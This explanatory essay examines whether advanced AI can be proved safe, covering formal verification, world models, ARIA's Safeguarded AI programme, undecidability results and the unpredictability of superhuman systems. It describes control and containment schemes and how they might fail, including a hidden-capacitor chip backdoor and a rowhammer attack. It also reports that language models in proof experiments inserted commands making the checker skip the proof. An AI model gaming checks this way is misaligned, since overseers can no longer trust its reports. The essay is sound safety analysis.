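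- The chemistry. Each letter turns into any particular wrong letter with probability at most 1 in 1,000, independently of the other letters.
- The quantity. The machine makes at most 10¹² copies of a strand per order.
- The supplies. Each bottle contains the chemical named on its label.
- The casing. Nobody can operate the pumps except through the controller.

A permitted order can come out as a particular listed sequence only if at least ten letters each go wrong in exactly the right way. The probability of this is at most (1/1,000)¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. The list contains a million sequences, so the probability that one copy matches any of them is at most 10⁻²⁴. With 10¹² copies, the probability that the order yields even one forbidden strand is at most 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion.

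A salesman might now say that the machine is safe to one part in a trillion. He would be running three claims together:

1. If a machine fits the model, the chance that an order yields a listed strand is at most one in a trillion.
2. This machine fits the model.
3. Strands that are not on the list are harmless.

The first claim is mathematics, and a proof checker can confirm it. The second is empirical, and people have to support it by measuring error rates and inspecting bottles and casings. Its most worrying assumption is independence, because a faulty valve might spoil many letters together, and multiplying the ten small probabilities would then give a result that is far too low. The third claim is also empirical, and it is false if somebody designs a new virus.

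Dalrymple and colleagues show how doubts about the model weaken the guarantee. If the verifier proves the specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the real system meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the model has a one in ten thousand chance of being wrong on any given day, a flawless proof covering ten years guarantees only about a 69 per cent chance that the system meets the specification throughout.

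They recommend monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simple backup if observations contradict the model. The synthesiser could regularly read back a sample of its strands and stop if it found too many errors. A synthesiser can simply stop, but a self-driving car on a motorway needs a backup that can bring it safely to the roadside. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again afterwards. Over thirty days the same formula gives 99.7 per cent. Monthly renewal helps only if the inspectors would notice that the model had become wrong.

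### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide if people could make it work.

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect, perhaps written with AI, that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
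| Specification (0 to 7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | A complete statement of everything humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | 6: tests that would cover every input if they ran for ever | A reliable limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They require a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. A level 8 verifier can stop after a finite time and report how much it has left unchecked. At level 9, the true probability of failure is never higher than the limit the verifier reports. They add that level 9 is good enough for formal proofs, since people can use a proof checker instead of reading the proofs themselves.

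The synthesiser's guarantee has a verifier at level 9, but its specification is only at level 3 because a list of forbidden sequences is a hand-written rule for one limited property. The model of its chemistry might reach level 3 after an expert audit. To reach level 4, somebody would have to prove that the model follows soundly from the laws of physics. A high grade for one part can't make up for a low grade for another, because even a perfect proof that the synthesiser follows the list wouldn't cover new viruses. Showing that a superintelligent system is safe in everything it does would take a specification near the top of the scale, and nobody has written one at that level yet.

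### Proofs about symbols and claims about matter

Engineers who are sceptical of these plans point out that mathematical proofs are about symbols. NASA engineers used formal verification on the lander software for the Perseverance rover, which reached Mars in 2021. Their proofs covered the program's internal logic, but not the descent through the Martian atmosphere or a short circuit in the computer. Companies have spent enormous sums on self-driving cars, yet no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. The sceptics argue that if proofs about physical behaviour were within reach, some industry would already be selling them.

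Defenders reply that engineers already rely on formal models for physical things, most often citing bridges. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of engineering brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. An AI system could design a bridge and attach a proof that the design obeys every rule in the engineers' code. Anyone could check the proof without trusting the designer.

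Such a proof would be useful, but it would show only that the design follows the rules. We would still rely on long experience, including many collapses, to know that bridges which follow the rules stay up. A maker of DNA synthesisers could build up a similar record, but the makers of the first superintelligent system would not have one, and they might not survive their first failure.

A more philosophical version of the objection concerns physics itself. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ben Goertzel, the critic of Yudkowsky's demand for proof, as warning that a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". Dalrymple and colleagues answer that today's theories seem completely accurate within certain limits, and that the specification can require the system to stay within them. This is a good answer for a synthesiser, since any new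 theory would have to agree with a huge number of experiments on ordinary matter. The more serious gap is between the basic laws and the machine. Engineers predict how a valve wears out using approximations they have tested over some range of conditions, rather than calculating it from quantum theory, so even a model based on impeccable physics depends on those tests.

### Bodies too complex to simulate

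Whether a new virus would harm people depends on what it does inside the human body, and biologists are very far from calculating that. In 2022, researchers in Illinois simulated twenty minutes in the life of a cell with an artificially reduced set of genes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, all more complicated than that one, and an infection can affect the body for years.

A simulation also needs starting data. In 2024, scientists at Google and their collaborators published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, roughly a millionth of the whole, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even perfect laws of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells. They propose to infer those facts from observations and to allow cautiously for what remains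 unknown.

Defenders say a proof doesn't have to simulate anything. For example, when a weight of mass m slides without friction on a spring of stiffness k, its energy ½mv² + ½kx² never changes, where x is its distance from the resting point and v is its speed. The first term can't be negative, so if the energy is at most E, the weight never gets further than √(2E/k) from the resting point. To prove this, nobody has to know where the weight started, only that its energy was at most E.

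The point is fair, though someone still has to find the quantity that stays fixed. Physicists have found one for the spring, but nobody has found one for an infection or for the behaviour of a large neural network, and such a quantity may not exist.

A better reply is that the synthesiser needs no model of the body if its specification is only a list of forbidden sequences. This reply works for the synthesisers Dalrymple and colleagues mention that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". But the critics are right about the larger promises. Elsewhere, Dalrymple and colleagues describe a synthesiser that should reject any sequence with the potential to damage human health, using a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Tegmark and Omohundro likewise want design software that works only on molecules it can prove safe for humans.

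Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that adequate world models are possible because the AI systems people fear most are ones that can carry out complicated plans reliably. If a machine can do that, they reason, the world must be predictable enough for someone to model. However, a defender has to understand more of the world than an attacker, who needs only one route that works. A burglar needs to know about only one loose window, and he can change his plan if he finds a dog in the kitchen. An AI's ability to carry out a plan may also depend on knowledge inside a neural network that no human can audit.

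Supporters of such proofs do have a strong reply to anyone who prefers another method. Every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them.

### Writing down harm

A forbidden list is easy to write because it doesn't require a definition of harm. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is harder to specify, because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances. Even false information is hard to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when somebody attaches it to the wrong event.

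Dalrymple and colleagues accept most of this. They consider a weaker rule, that the chatbot must never give advice it believes to be harmful, but verifying it would require reading beliefs out of a neural network. People can also measure something easier, such as the number of complaints. But a system under heavy pressure to reduce complaints may find ways to do so without reducing harm. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A more capable system needs a more accurate specification.

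One remedy is to specify the result for the whole machine. Nobody can define exactly which camera images show a pedestrian, but engineers can require that a self-driving car not hit anyone. Another is to choose a rule stricter than necessary, so that anything obeying it is safe, even though it also forbids many harmless things. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI systems to help by proposing specifications and finding cases in which two of them disagree. These remedies help when people can say which outcome they want to avoid, but they are less helpful with a system that acts throughout society and may cause harms nobody has thought of.

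Software raises the same difficulty. A program could send another company's database a series of ordinary requests that trigger an unknown bug. Proving that it never will would require a description of every system it could reach, including all their undiscovered faults. Tegmark and Omohundro's approach avoids this problem by protecting the database instead. If its owners prove that no sequence of requests can damage it, they don't need to predict what any program will send.

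This is probably the best idea in the programme, because it replaces an impossible question about a superintelligent system with a manageable one about a database. It works only for things people have protected, so an AI system that obtained its own laboratory, with older equipment that doesn't check proofs, would be outside the scheme. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore call for global standards that cover all powerful hardware, which is as much a political task as a mathematical one.

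### Matching the proof to the machine

A valid proof about a synthesiser's design doesn't show that the machine a buyer receives matches that design. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack in which someone adds a hidden capacitor, a tiny store of electric charge, to a computer chip. A rare instruction charges it little by little until it opens a back door. A proof about the official design would still be valid, but it wouldn't apply to the altered chip.

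They suggest protecting the factory, designing hardware that is easy to inspect, and fitting sensors that erase the device's secret keys if someone tampers with it. They acknowledge that an attacker could deliberately trigger the sensors to disable the machine. They would like a proof that the sensors detect every physically possible attack, but that proof would need its own world model containing every physically possible attack.

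The problem is worse for a chatbot on the internet, because users see only its messages and can't inspect the computer that sends them. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that proof certificates will let rival companies and governments check each other's claims with very little trust. Anyone can check the theorem, but to check that it applies, they would need access to the hardware and software, which AI companies guard closely. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann lists this among the problems that need further work and points to cryptographic techniques that can confirm a fact about a system without revealing its secrets.

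Critics also doubt that AI will help in time, because an AI able to model biology and society accurately might already be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues propose training a system only on mathematics and computer science and letting it do nothing but add theorems to a library. Language models have recently improved quickly at writing proofs, which supports that part of the proposal. There is much less evidence that AI can produce trustworthy world models and specifications, which most of the objections concern.

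### Why Yudkowsky and Soares do not ask for a proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are among the people most afraid of superintelligence, but they do not insist on proof that it is safe. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that a proof that a superintelligent system will be good is probably impossible even in principle.

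Their reason is that any proof about behaviour in the real world depends on beliefs about how the world works. They quote Einstein, who said of the laws of mathematics that "as far as they are certain, they do not refer to reality". In their example, someone might prove from a circuit diagram that a program cannot change a certain memory cell, but the proof assumes ideal transistors. In a real computer, a program can use a "rowhammer" attack to change the cell without writing to it. The program rapidly rewrites the cells on either side, which disturbs the protected cell electrically.

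Dalrymple and colleagues could reply that engineers can add the disturbance to the model and prove a better theorem. Engineering normally improves this way, and it works well when people discover the problem before it does serious damage, but a superintelligent system might find the next omission from the model before they do.

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that demanding proof probably wouldn't be worthwhile even if it were possible, and that society is right to take justified risks. They compare AI development to a car heading for a cliff, as opposed to one with faulty seatbelts, because in their view disaster is the likely outcome and not a small remaining risk. Critics who respond to warnings about AI by pointing out that nothing is ever certain, as some do, therefore don't answer their argument. If the risk is that large, a proof with honest assumptions could be valuable without providing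 certainty, as long as it made the risk small.

### What ARIA has funded and dropped

The largest practical test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. According to Ammann, a co-author of the paper, the original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act in the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

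The programme had three strands: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to train AI systems to use those tools, and applications. ARIA dropped the second strand in late 2025, shortly before the application deadline for its main phase. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. Commercial AI models were improving so fast that he expected many of the necessary abilities to appear without ARIA's help. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools.

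ARIA then cut back the physical applications. It cancelled a planned second round of funding for AI in "cyber-physical" systems, in which software controls or interacts with physical processes, and turned to cybersecurity instead. It let the first-round projects finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the agency had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than giving people a general-purpose chatbot. That plan assumed that the most dangerous models might not become openly available, and ARIA concluded that events had proved this wrong. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser.

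ARIA has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, which test whether AI can help write proofs for software and hardware in real use. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In an earlier American military programme, verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems such as a crewed helicopter. Verifying those components took a great deal of human effort, and ARIA wants to find out whether AI can do it much faster.

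Some work on physical systems continues. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains, and is now working with companies to apply the models. ARIA is still building and testing its main toolkit, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

The programme set out to guarantee what powerful AI systems would do, but it now mainly uses AI to make other systems harder to attack. Ammann says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA gives the speed of AI progress as its reason for the change, not a failure to model the physical world, though sceptics could point out that it has retreated to software, where they always said formal methods worked. Proofs of safety in the physical world, the harder half of the original idea, remain largely untested, but Ammann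 still lists energy grids and medical-device controllers as possible later applications.

One of her open questions is whether the leading AI models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. The answer matters even more if people also use those models to write specifications and world models.

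## Why no general safety checker can exist, and what follows from that

No program can read the code of every possible AI system and always report correctly whether the system is safe. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, building on Alan Turing's work from the 1930s. The theorems alone don't show that nobody can ever verify a superintelligent system. Some writers draw that conclusion, but it would require further premises.

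### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to determine from a program's code and input whether it will finish. Running the program gives the answer only if it finishes, because a program that is still running after a year may stop the next day.

It can be hard to tell whether even a very short program will halt. Suppose a program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and halts when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It will halt only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false. A general method for solving the halting problem would settle that conjecture and many others like it.

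Turing proved that no general method can determine whether any given program will halt on a given input. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. We could then build a program D that takes the code of any program as its input and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own code. D loops for ever if H returns "halts" and stops if H returns "runs for ever". When D is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong either way and cannot exist. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable, which means that no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

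### From halting to harm

Now suppose somebody sells a harm checker, which reads any program and always determines correctly whether it would do harm. Take any program P, together with its input, and build a new program Q with two instructions:

1. Run P, with no connection to the outside world.
2. Delete a hospital's patient records.

P can't hurt anyone while it runs, and Q reaches the second instruction only if P halts. So Q is harmful exactly when P halts, and a checker that could determine whether Q is harmful could also determine whether P halts. Since P could be any program, the checker would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so the checker cannot exist. If P is the program that tests Goldbach's conjecture, the patient records are safe only if the conjecture is true.

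The same argument applies to other kinds of behaviour. By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial property of what a program computes is undecidable, where non-trivial means that some programs have the property and others don't. The theorem applies to behaviour, not to the text of the code, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. A checker can easily determine whether a program has fewer than 100 lines, or whether it contains any instruction for sending data over a network. Such checks are useful because a simple fact about the code sometimes guarantees a fact about behaviour. For example, a program with no instruction for sending data, and no way to acquire one, won't send anything.

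### The containment paper

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues published the best-known application to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). They imagined a control program that lets a superintelligent system act only if its action won't harm people, which requires the program to determine whether harm will follow. They used the reduction above, with a program called HaltHarm as Q, to conclude that no algorithm can determine this in every case.

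To connect this with superintelligence, they assumed that a superintelligent system must be able to run any program, that its input may be as complicated as the state of the world, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. They dismissed formal verification because it works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, while people would want a superintelligent system to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

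When a journal published the work in January 2021, the Max Planck Society, where some of the researchers worked, announced it under the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. In the journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) are more careful. They explain that Turing's result doesn't make every program unpredictable, and they accept that approximate methods could judge harmfulness with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". They point out that people already use smartphones without any proof that opening an app won't set off a nuclear war, but they doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligent system.

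The paper illustrates how hard such questions get with tiny abstract computers that have only five internal states. When it was written, nobody had been able to establish whether about 40 of these machines ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The theorem still stands, since no method will work for machines of every size, but people sometimes succeed with particular machines that had looked hopeless.

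### From "no general checker" to "no verified superintelligence"

In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider concludes that complete control of a superintelligent system is impossible. The argument relies partly on the containment paper and partly on other results, including Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. Haider defines complete control as fully predicting the system's actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every scenario. The first is trajectory prediction and the second is property prediction, so proving that trajectory prediction is impossible doesn't show whether property prediction is possible.

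The argument from undecidability can be set out in four steps:

1. No algorithm correctly determines, for every program, whether it is harmful.
2. A superintelligent system can run any program.
3. So anyone who wants to show that the system is safe must be able to determine, for every program, whether it is harmful.
4. So nobody can show that a superintelligent system is safe.

Turing and Rice established the first step. The second is plausible and not very demanding, since a laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory. The third step is mistaken. Suppose a machine runs any program a visitor types in, but its only output is a display limited to digits. Nobody has a general method for predicting which digit will come next or whether the machine will ever finish, but it is easy to prove that the machine will never display a letter. The seL4 proof applies the same reasoning on a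 useful scale, since it covers any program that runs on the kernel.

The third step would be correct for a machine that passes every output of the visitor's program straight to the hospital's database, because the safety of the records would then depend on what an arbitrary program does. The argument is therefore a good reason not to build systems like that.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a related reply from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, points out that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Designers can choose a program and its safety proof together, and discard any program they can't verify. They could also build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

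CSER adds that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. This is reassuring only for code that people write by hand, and nobody writes the weights of a neural network. A developer who trains a network first and looks for a proof afterwards has given up most of the freedom to choose a design that can be proved safe. Such a proof may not exist, either. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, for any fixed set of consistent axioms rich enough for arithmetic, there are programs that run for ever although the axioms can't prove it. This kind of unprovability can affect a single program, whereas undecidability applies to whole classes of programs.

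### Checkers that may answer "don't know"

The theorems rule out a checker that always reaches a verdict and is always right, but they allow one that is right whenever it approves a program and otherwise gives no verdict, as interval bound propagation does for neural networks. Programmers use such checkers every day. The Java compiler, for example, rejects a program unless it can establish that every local variable has a value before the program uses it. Suppose a program sets x to 1 if it is raining and later prints x, again only if it is raining. The compiler rejects this harmless program because its rules don't connect the two conditions, but the programmer can get it to compile by rewriting a line.

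Regulators could likewise refuse every AI system that their checker doesn't approve. The nonzero error rate that Alfonseca and colleagues mention can consist entirely of false alarms, so it doesn't mean that any harmful system must get through. It doesn't matter much if the checker rejects countless safe systems, because a developer needs only one that passes. The theorems don't settle whether any useful system would pass, which is an engineering question.

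As Gumbau Mezquita describes it, a checker can't be sound (it never approves an unsafe system), complete (it approves every safe one) and tractable (it finishes in reasonable time) all at once. He counts the loss of completeness as a real sacrifice, because a system that must prove each action safe will be unable to take some safe actions whose proofs are too long. Patients could even die if a system that runs an intensive care ward has to wait for a proof. Giving up completeness still seems reasonable for a system that might kill everyone.

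An approval scheme therefore has to require developers to build systems in a way that makes evidence of their safety available. Regulators can't let companies build systems however they like and then use a universal scanner to sort the safe from the unsafe. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) reaches this conclusion from the same theorems, arguing that safety should come from the system's architecture rather than from attempts to correct an arbitrary model afterwards.

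### Finite memory

Turing's theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory. A real computer with n bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states. If it runs without outside input for more than 2ⁿ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will repeat the same loop for ever. So we can find out whether it halts by running it for 2ⁿ steps.

The question is therefore decidable for real machines, but this method is hopeless in practice. A single megabit of memory, less than a typical photograph needs, allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, a number with more than 300,000 digits. Melo and colleagues suggest that people could deal with about 2⁸⁰ states, which a machine reaches with 80 bits, enough to store ten letters of text. Verification becomes feasible when one argument covers many states at once. For example, the invariant for the car park takes the same few lines whether there are 100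 spaces or a billion.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that finiteness doesn't help much. Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no algorithm can identify all the statements that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a self-modifying system could turn into any of a vast range of finite machines, so a certificate for one is not enough. But this theorem, like Rice's, rules out a method that works for all statements, and the car-park proof, which holds for every finite number of spaces, didn't require one.

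### Whether checkable designs are too weak

When Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss formal verification, they in effect argue that a design restricted enough to check would be too restricted to be superintelligent. We can test this by looking at how much capability particular restrictions remove.

Melo and colleagues want to require that an AI system always stops. A limit of 10³⁰ steps would guarantee this while barely restricting the system, since a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need more than 30,000 years to reach the limit. But a system can do a great deal of harm before it stops.

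Melo and colleagues therefore add a filter. A separate program, the judge, examines every output. If the judge rejects one, the system gives a harmless standard reply instead. It is easy to prove that no output leaves without the judge's approval, and the proof works for any AI that always stops, however intelligent, so this design isn't too weak. But someone has to write the judge, which they concede is the main difficulty. A judge that examines outputs one at a time may also miss harm that builds up, as when ten orders for ordinary chemicals together supply the ingredients of a bomb.

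An AI agent typically runs a language model repeatedly, with each output affecting the next input, so the agent may never stop even if every run does. Melo and colleagues would force it to end in one of about 32 final states, few enough for human specialists to examine individually. This would severely restrict any system meant to run a laboratory for years.

The rejoinder is wrong as a claim about logic, because the seL4 kernel can run any program and the filter can surround any AI that stops, but it is much more plausible as a claim about engineering. A judge that could tell whether a new drug or an economic plan is harmful would need much of the same knowledge as the system it judges. At present that knowledge exists mostly in people and trained networks, and nobody can verify either. Better methods might change this, since Rice's theorem does not rule it out.

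### Who checks the checker

*Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) gives a different reason for pessimism. We can trust a proof only as much as we trust whoever or whatever checked it. The checker may contain a mistake, so it should be checked too, and so should that check, and so on. The chain usually ends with a human, whose reasoning nobody knows how to verify. Our confidence can therefore grow but never reach 100 per cent. Yampolskiy adds that an AI can serve as a verifier, and infers that AI is "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe".

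The regress also applies to the proof of Pythagoras' theorem, and Yampolskiy admits that it applies to his own paper, which he says is not guaranteed to be correct "but probably is". The regress rules out only certainty. He also grants that probabilistic methods should give us as much assurance "as we are willing to pay for", which concedes a lot to anyone who only wanted the risk to be very small.

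In practice, people keep the chain short by making the checker very small, and they can write more than one. If two independent checkers each have a one in a thousand chance of accepting a particular false proof, the chance that both accept it is one in a million, provided nobody is looking for proofs that fool both. An untrusted AI that writes the proofs might look for them, and language models in the vericoding experiments already submitted answers with commands that make the checker skip the proof. A flaw that would never matter to an honest mathematician could matter a great deal when such an AI writes the proofs, so the regress deserves more attention for superintelligent systems than for ordinary mathematics.

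Yampolskiy also suggests, without proof, that capability and control are like position and momentum in quantum physics, so that more of one means less of the other. This idea is closer to his separate argument that people can't predict a mind superior to their own.

### A theorem about safe and trusted systems

Two recent papers try to prove that safety conflicts with generality. In the first, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, define three terms:

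- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an AGI (artificial general intelligence) if, for every problem to which a human has a provably correct solution, it has at least some chance of solving the problem too.

The theorem is that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI all at once. The proof resembles Turing's. Suppose a system A judges whether programs always halt. Let G be a program that runs A on G's own code. If A returns "halts", G loops forever, and otherwise G stops. The answer "halts" would therefore be false, so if A is safe it never gives that answer, and G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this short proof that G halts, but A can't give that answer without making it false. A human can therefore solve a problem that A can't, so A is not an AGI. Developers could train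 a new system to give the right answer about G, but the same method would then produce another program that the new system can't answer correctly.

This sketch assumes that A always finishes and uses no randomness, but the full proof drops both assumptions. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results about planning and about finding routes through networks. They also prove a finite version. For any number of steps T, there is a program with a short proof that it won't halt within T steps, but a safe A must run for almost T steps before it can give that answer.

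The mathematics looks right, but the definitions of "safe" and "AGI" are far from the usual ones. "Safe" here means never saying anything false, so a system that builds a weapon could still count as safe, while one that gives the wrong answer about G counts as unsafe even if it has hurt nobody. The definition of AGI is so strict that failing a single puzzle about itself disqualifies a system. People fail such puzzles too. If we ask Tom, "Will you answer no to this question?", he is wrong whether he says yes or no. If he keeps quiet, his friends can correctly report that he didn't answer no, but nobody would conclude that they are more intelligent than he is.

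Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their definitions are strict, that looser versions of the three properties may be compatible, and that a safe system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Their paper is a preprint that lists no journal or conference, so it can't be assumed to have been peer-reviewed.

### A theorem about systems that modify themselves

The second paper, by Gumbau Mezquita, is a June 2026 preprint that also lists no journal. It represents an AI system as a program and safety as a set of permitted behaviours. A program is safe if the function it computes, meaning its output for every possible input, belongs to that set. For systems that don't change, the paper mainly applies the theorems of Rice, Gödel and Trakhtenbrot.

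The newer part concerns self-modification, modelled as a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can identify all the programs that keep their status under this rule, meaning that safe ones stay safe and unsafe ones stay unsafe. His proof treats keeping that status as a non-trivial property of what a program computes, so Rice's theorem applies. The proof requires the rule to depend only on what a program computes and to make at least one safe program unsafe. It also requires that a program that never produces any output count as unsafe and stay unsafe.

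That last condition is odd, since most people would consider a machine that never does anything the safest of all. The definition of safety also leaves out the setting the system operates in.

Gumbau Mezquita then draws two conclusions that go beyond his theorem. His own example contradicts one of them, that no algorithm can determine whether a system already known to be safe will stay safe after its next change. In the example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the rule for changing programs cuts each one down so that it answers at most the input 0. So if we know that a program is safe, we also know that its first change will make it unsafe. The undecidability comes from the programs whose present safety we don't know.

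A system can keep changing and still be certified permanently, contrary to his other conclusion that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing. A different rule gives a counterexample under the same definition of safety. For each input, if the old program's answer is even, the new program's answer is 2 higher, and if the old answer is odd or missing, the new program never answers. This rule meets all his conditions, since a program that always answers 1 goes from safe to unsafe. But a program that always answers 0 becomes one that always answers 2, then one that always answers 4, and so on without end. We can prove that every version will always answer, because adding 2 to an even number gives another even number.

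A more realistic design would let an AI system rewrite everything except a small verified component that controls its access to the outside world. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that limiting the permitted changes can avoid his theorem, but with some loss of capacity for self-improvement. Nobody knows how large that loss would be.

He also argues that having one AI supervise another doesn't help, because a supervisor able to audit a general system would have to be just as general, and so just as hard to verify. This worry is reasonable if the supervisor has to work everything out for itself. A small proof checker avoids the problem because whoever wrote the proof has done the difficult part.

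## Predicting a system more capable than its designers

Rice's theorem applies to programs regardless of their intelligence, but another argument for pessimism depends on the system being more intelligent than its designers. Such a system will think of things that they wouldn't, so it seems that they can't know in advance what it will do.

### A better chess player

The novelist Vernor Vinge met this problem when he wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, quotes his account of submitting a similar story to the editor John Campbell, whose rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can call a character a genius but can't give the character ideas that the author is unable to have.

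Yudkowsky developed this into a claim about machines. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones, except where the task is simple enough for perfect play. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers couldn't play nearly that well, so they can't have known its moves in advance.

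But the chess program's programmers did know that it would try to win, and they had good reason to think it would beat most people. As a chess program improves, its programmers become more confident that it will win, even though they are less able to predict its next move.

You can predict that Deep Blue will beat you at chess without being able to predict its moves, even though the result depends only on the moves. Arbital explains this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. At each turn, you estimate how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random according to those probabilities. Your forecast for the next move is therefore the same for both programs, but you should expect a much easier game against RandomBlue. A move you thought very unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, you have probably missed the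 reason it is good. You can predict that Deep Blue will win because you know how it chooses its moves.

One reader objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program on paper. This is true in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person taking one second per position would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. Vinge's principle therefore concerns what people can predict without a machine's help. People could also run a second copy of the program to see what it does, but with a superintelligent system this would mean switching it on before they had shown it to be safe.

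### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned Vinge's observation into a proof by contradiction. He defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions a system will take, even if we know its final goals. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligent system.
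2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the system.
4. But a superintelligent system is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition in the first line is false.

The second line should require that the prediction come in time, since a person who takes six years to predict a decision can't make it when it's needed. With that repair, the argument works about as well as the one about Deep Blue. But the first line is about predicting all the system's decisions, so the contradiction shows only that people will fail to predict some of them. A beginner can often predict that a grandmaster will complete an exchange of queens without being able to play as well as the grandmaster.

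Yampolskiy's proof also doesn't rule out property prediction. Suppose a chess program chooses its moves by a method nobody understands, but a simple routine blocks any illegal move. Anna predicts that all its moves will be legal, and she is right however clever the program is. Applied to this prediction, the proof would start from "Anna can accurately predict that every move will be legal" and infer that Anna can make the same moves. This doesn't follow, because there may be thirty legal moves and she has no idea which one the program will choose.

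Yampolskiy accepts that people can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps, but he still concludes that unpredictability will always make "100% safe AI an impossibility". That may be true for other reasons, such as the chance that any world model is wrong, but his proof doesn't establish it.

His better point is that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and most of them are unsafe. People who ask a machine to eliminate a disease have to care a great deal about how it does so, whereas Deep Blue's programmers didn't have to care how it won, because no chess move could hurt anyone.

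### Knowing what the system is trying to do

Deep Blue's programmers could predict the outcome because they had written the goal into the program. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Pessimism about AI Safety*, doubt that anyone can do the same with a modern AI system, because its goals, if it has any, come from training and are hard to identify. They imagine a robot that learns to find the red square in a labyrinth. It always succeeds, but when it gets some red paint, it covers the ground with it. Its learned goal was to have red ground, which in the labyrinth led to the same behavior as the goal of finding the square. To know that the robot had learned the wrong goal, its makers would have had to predict what it would do with paint, but they had hoped to use its goal to make that kind of prediction.

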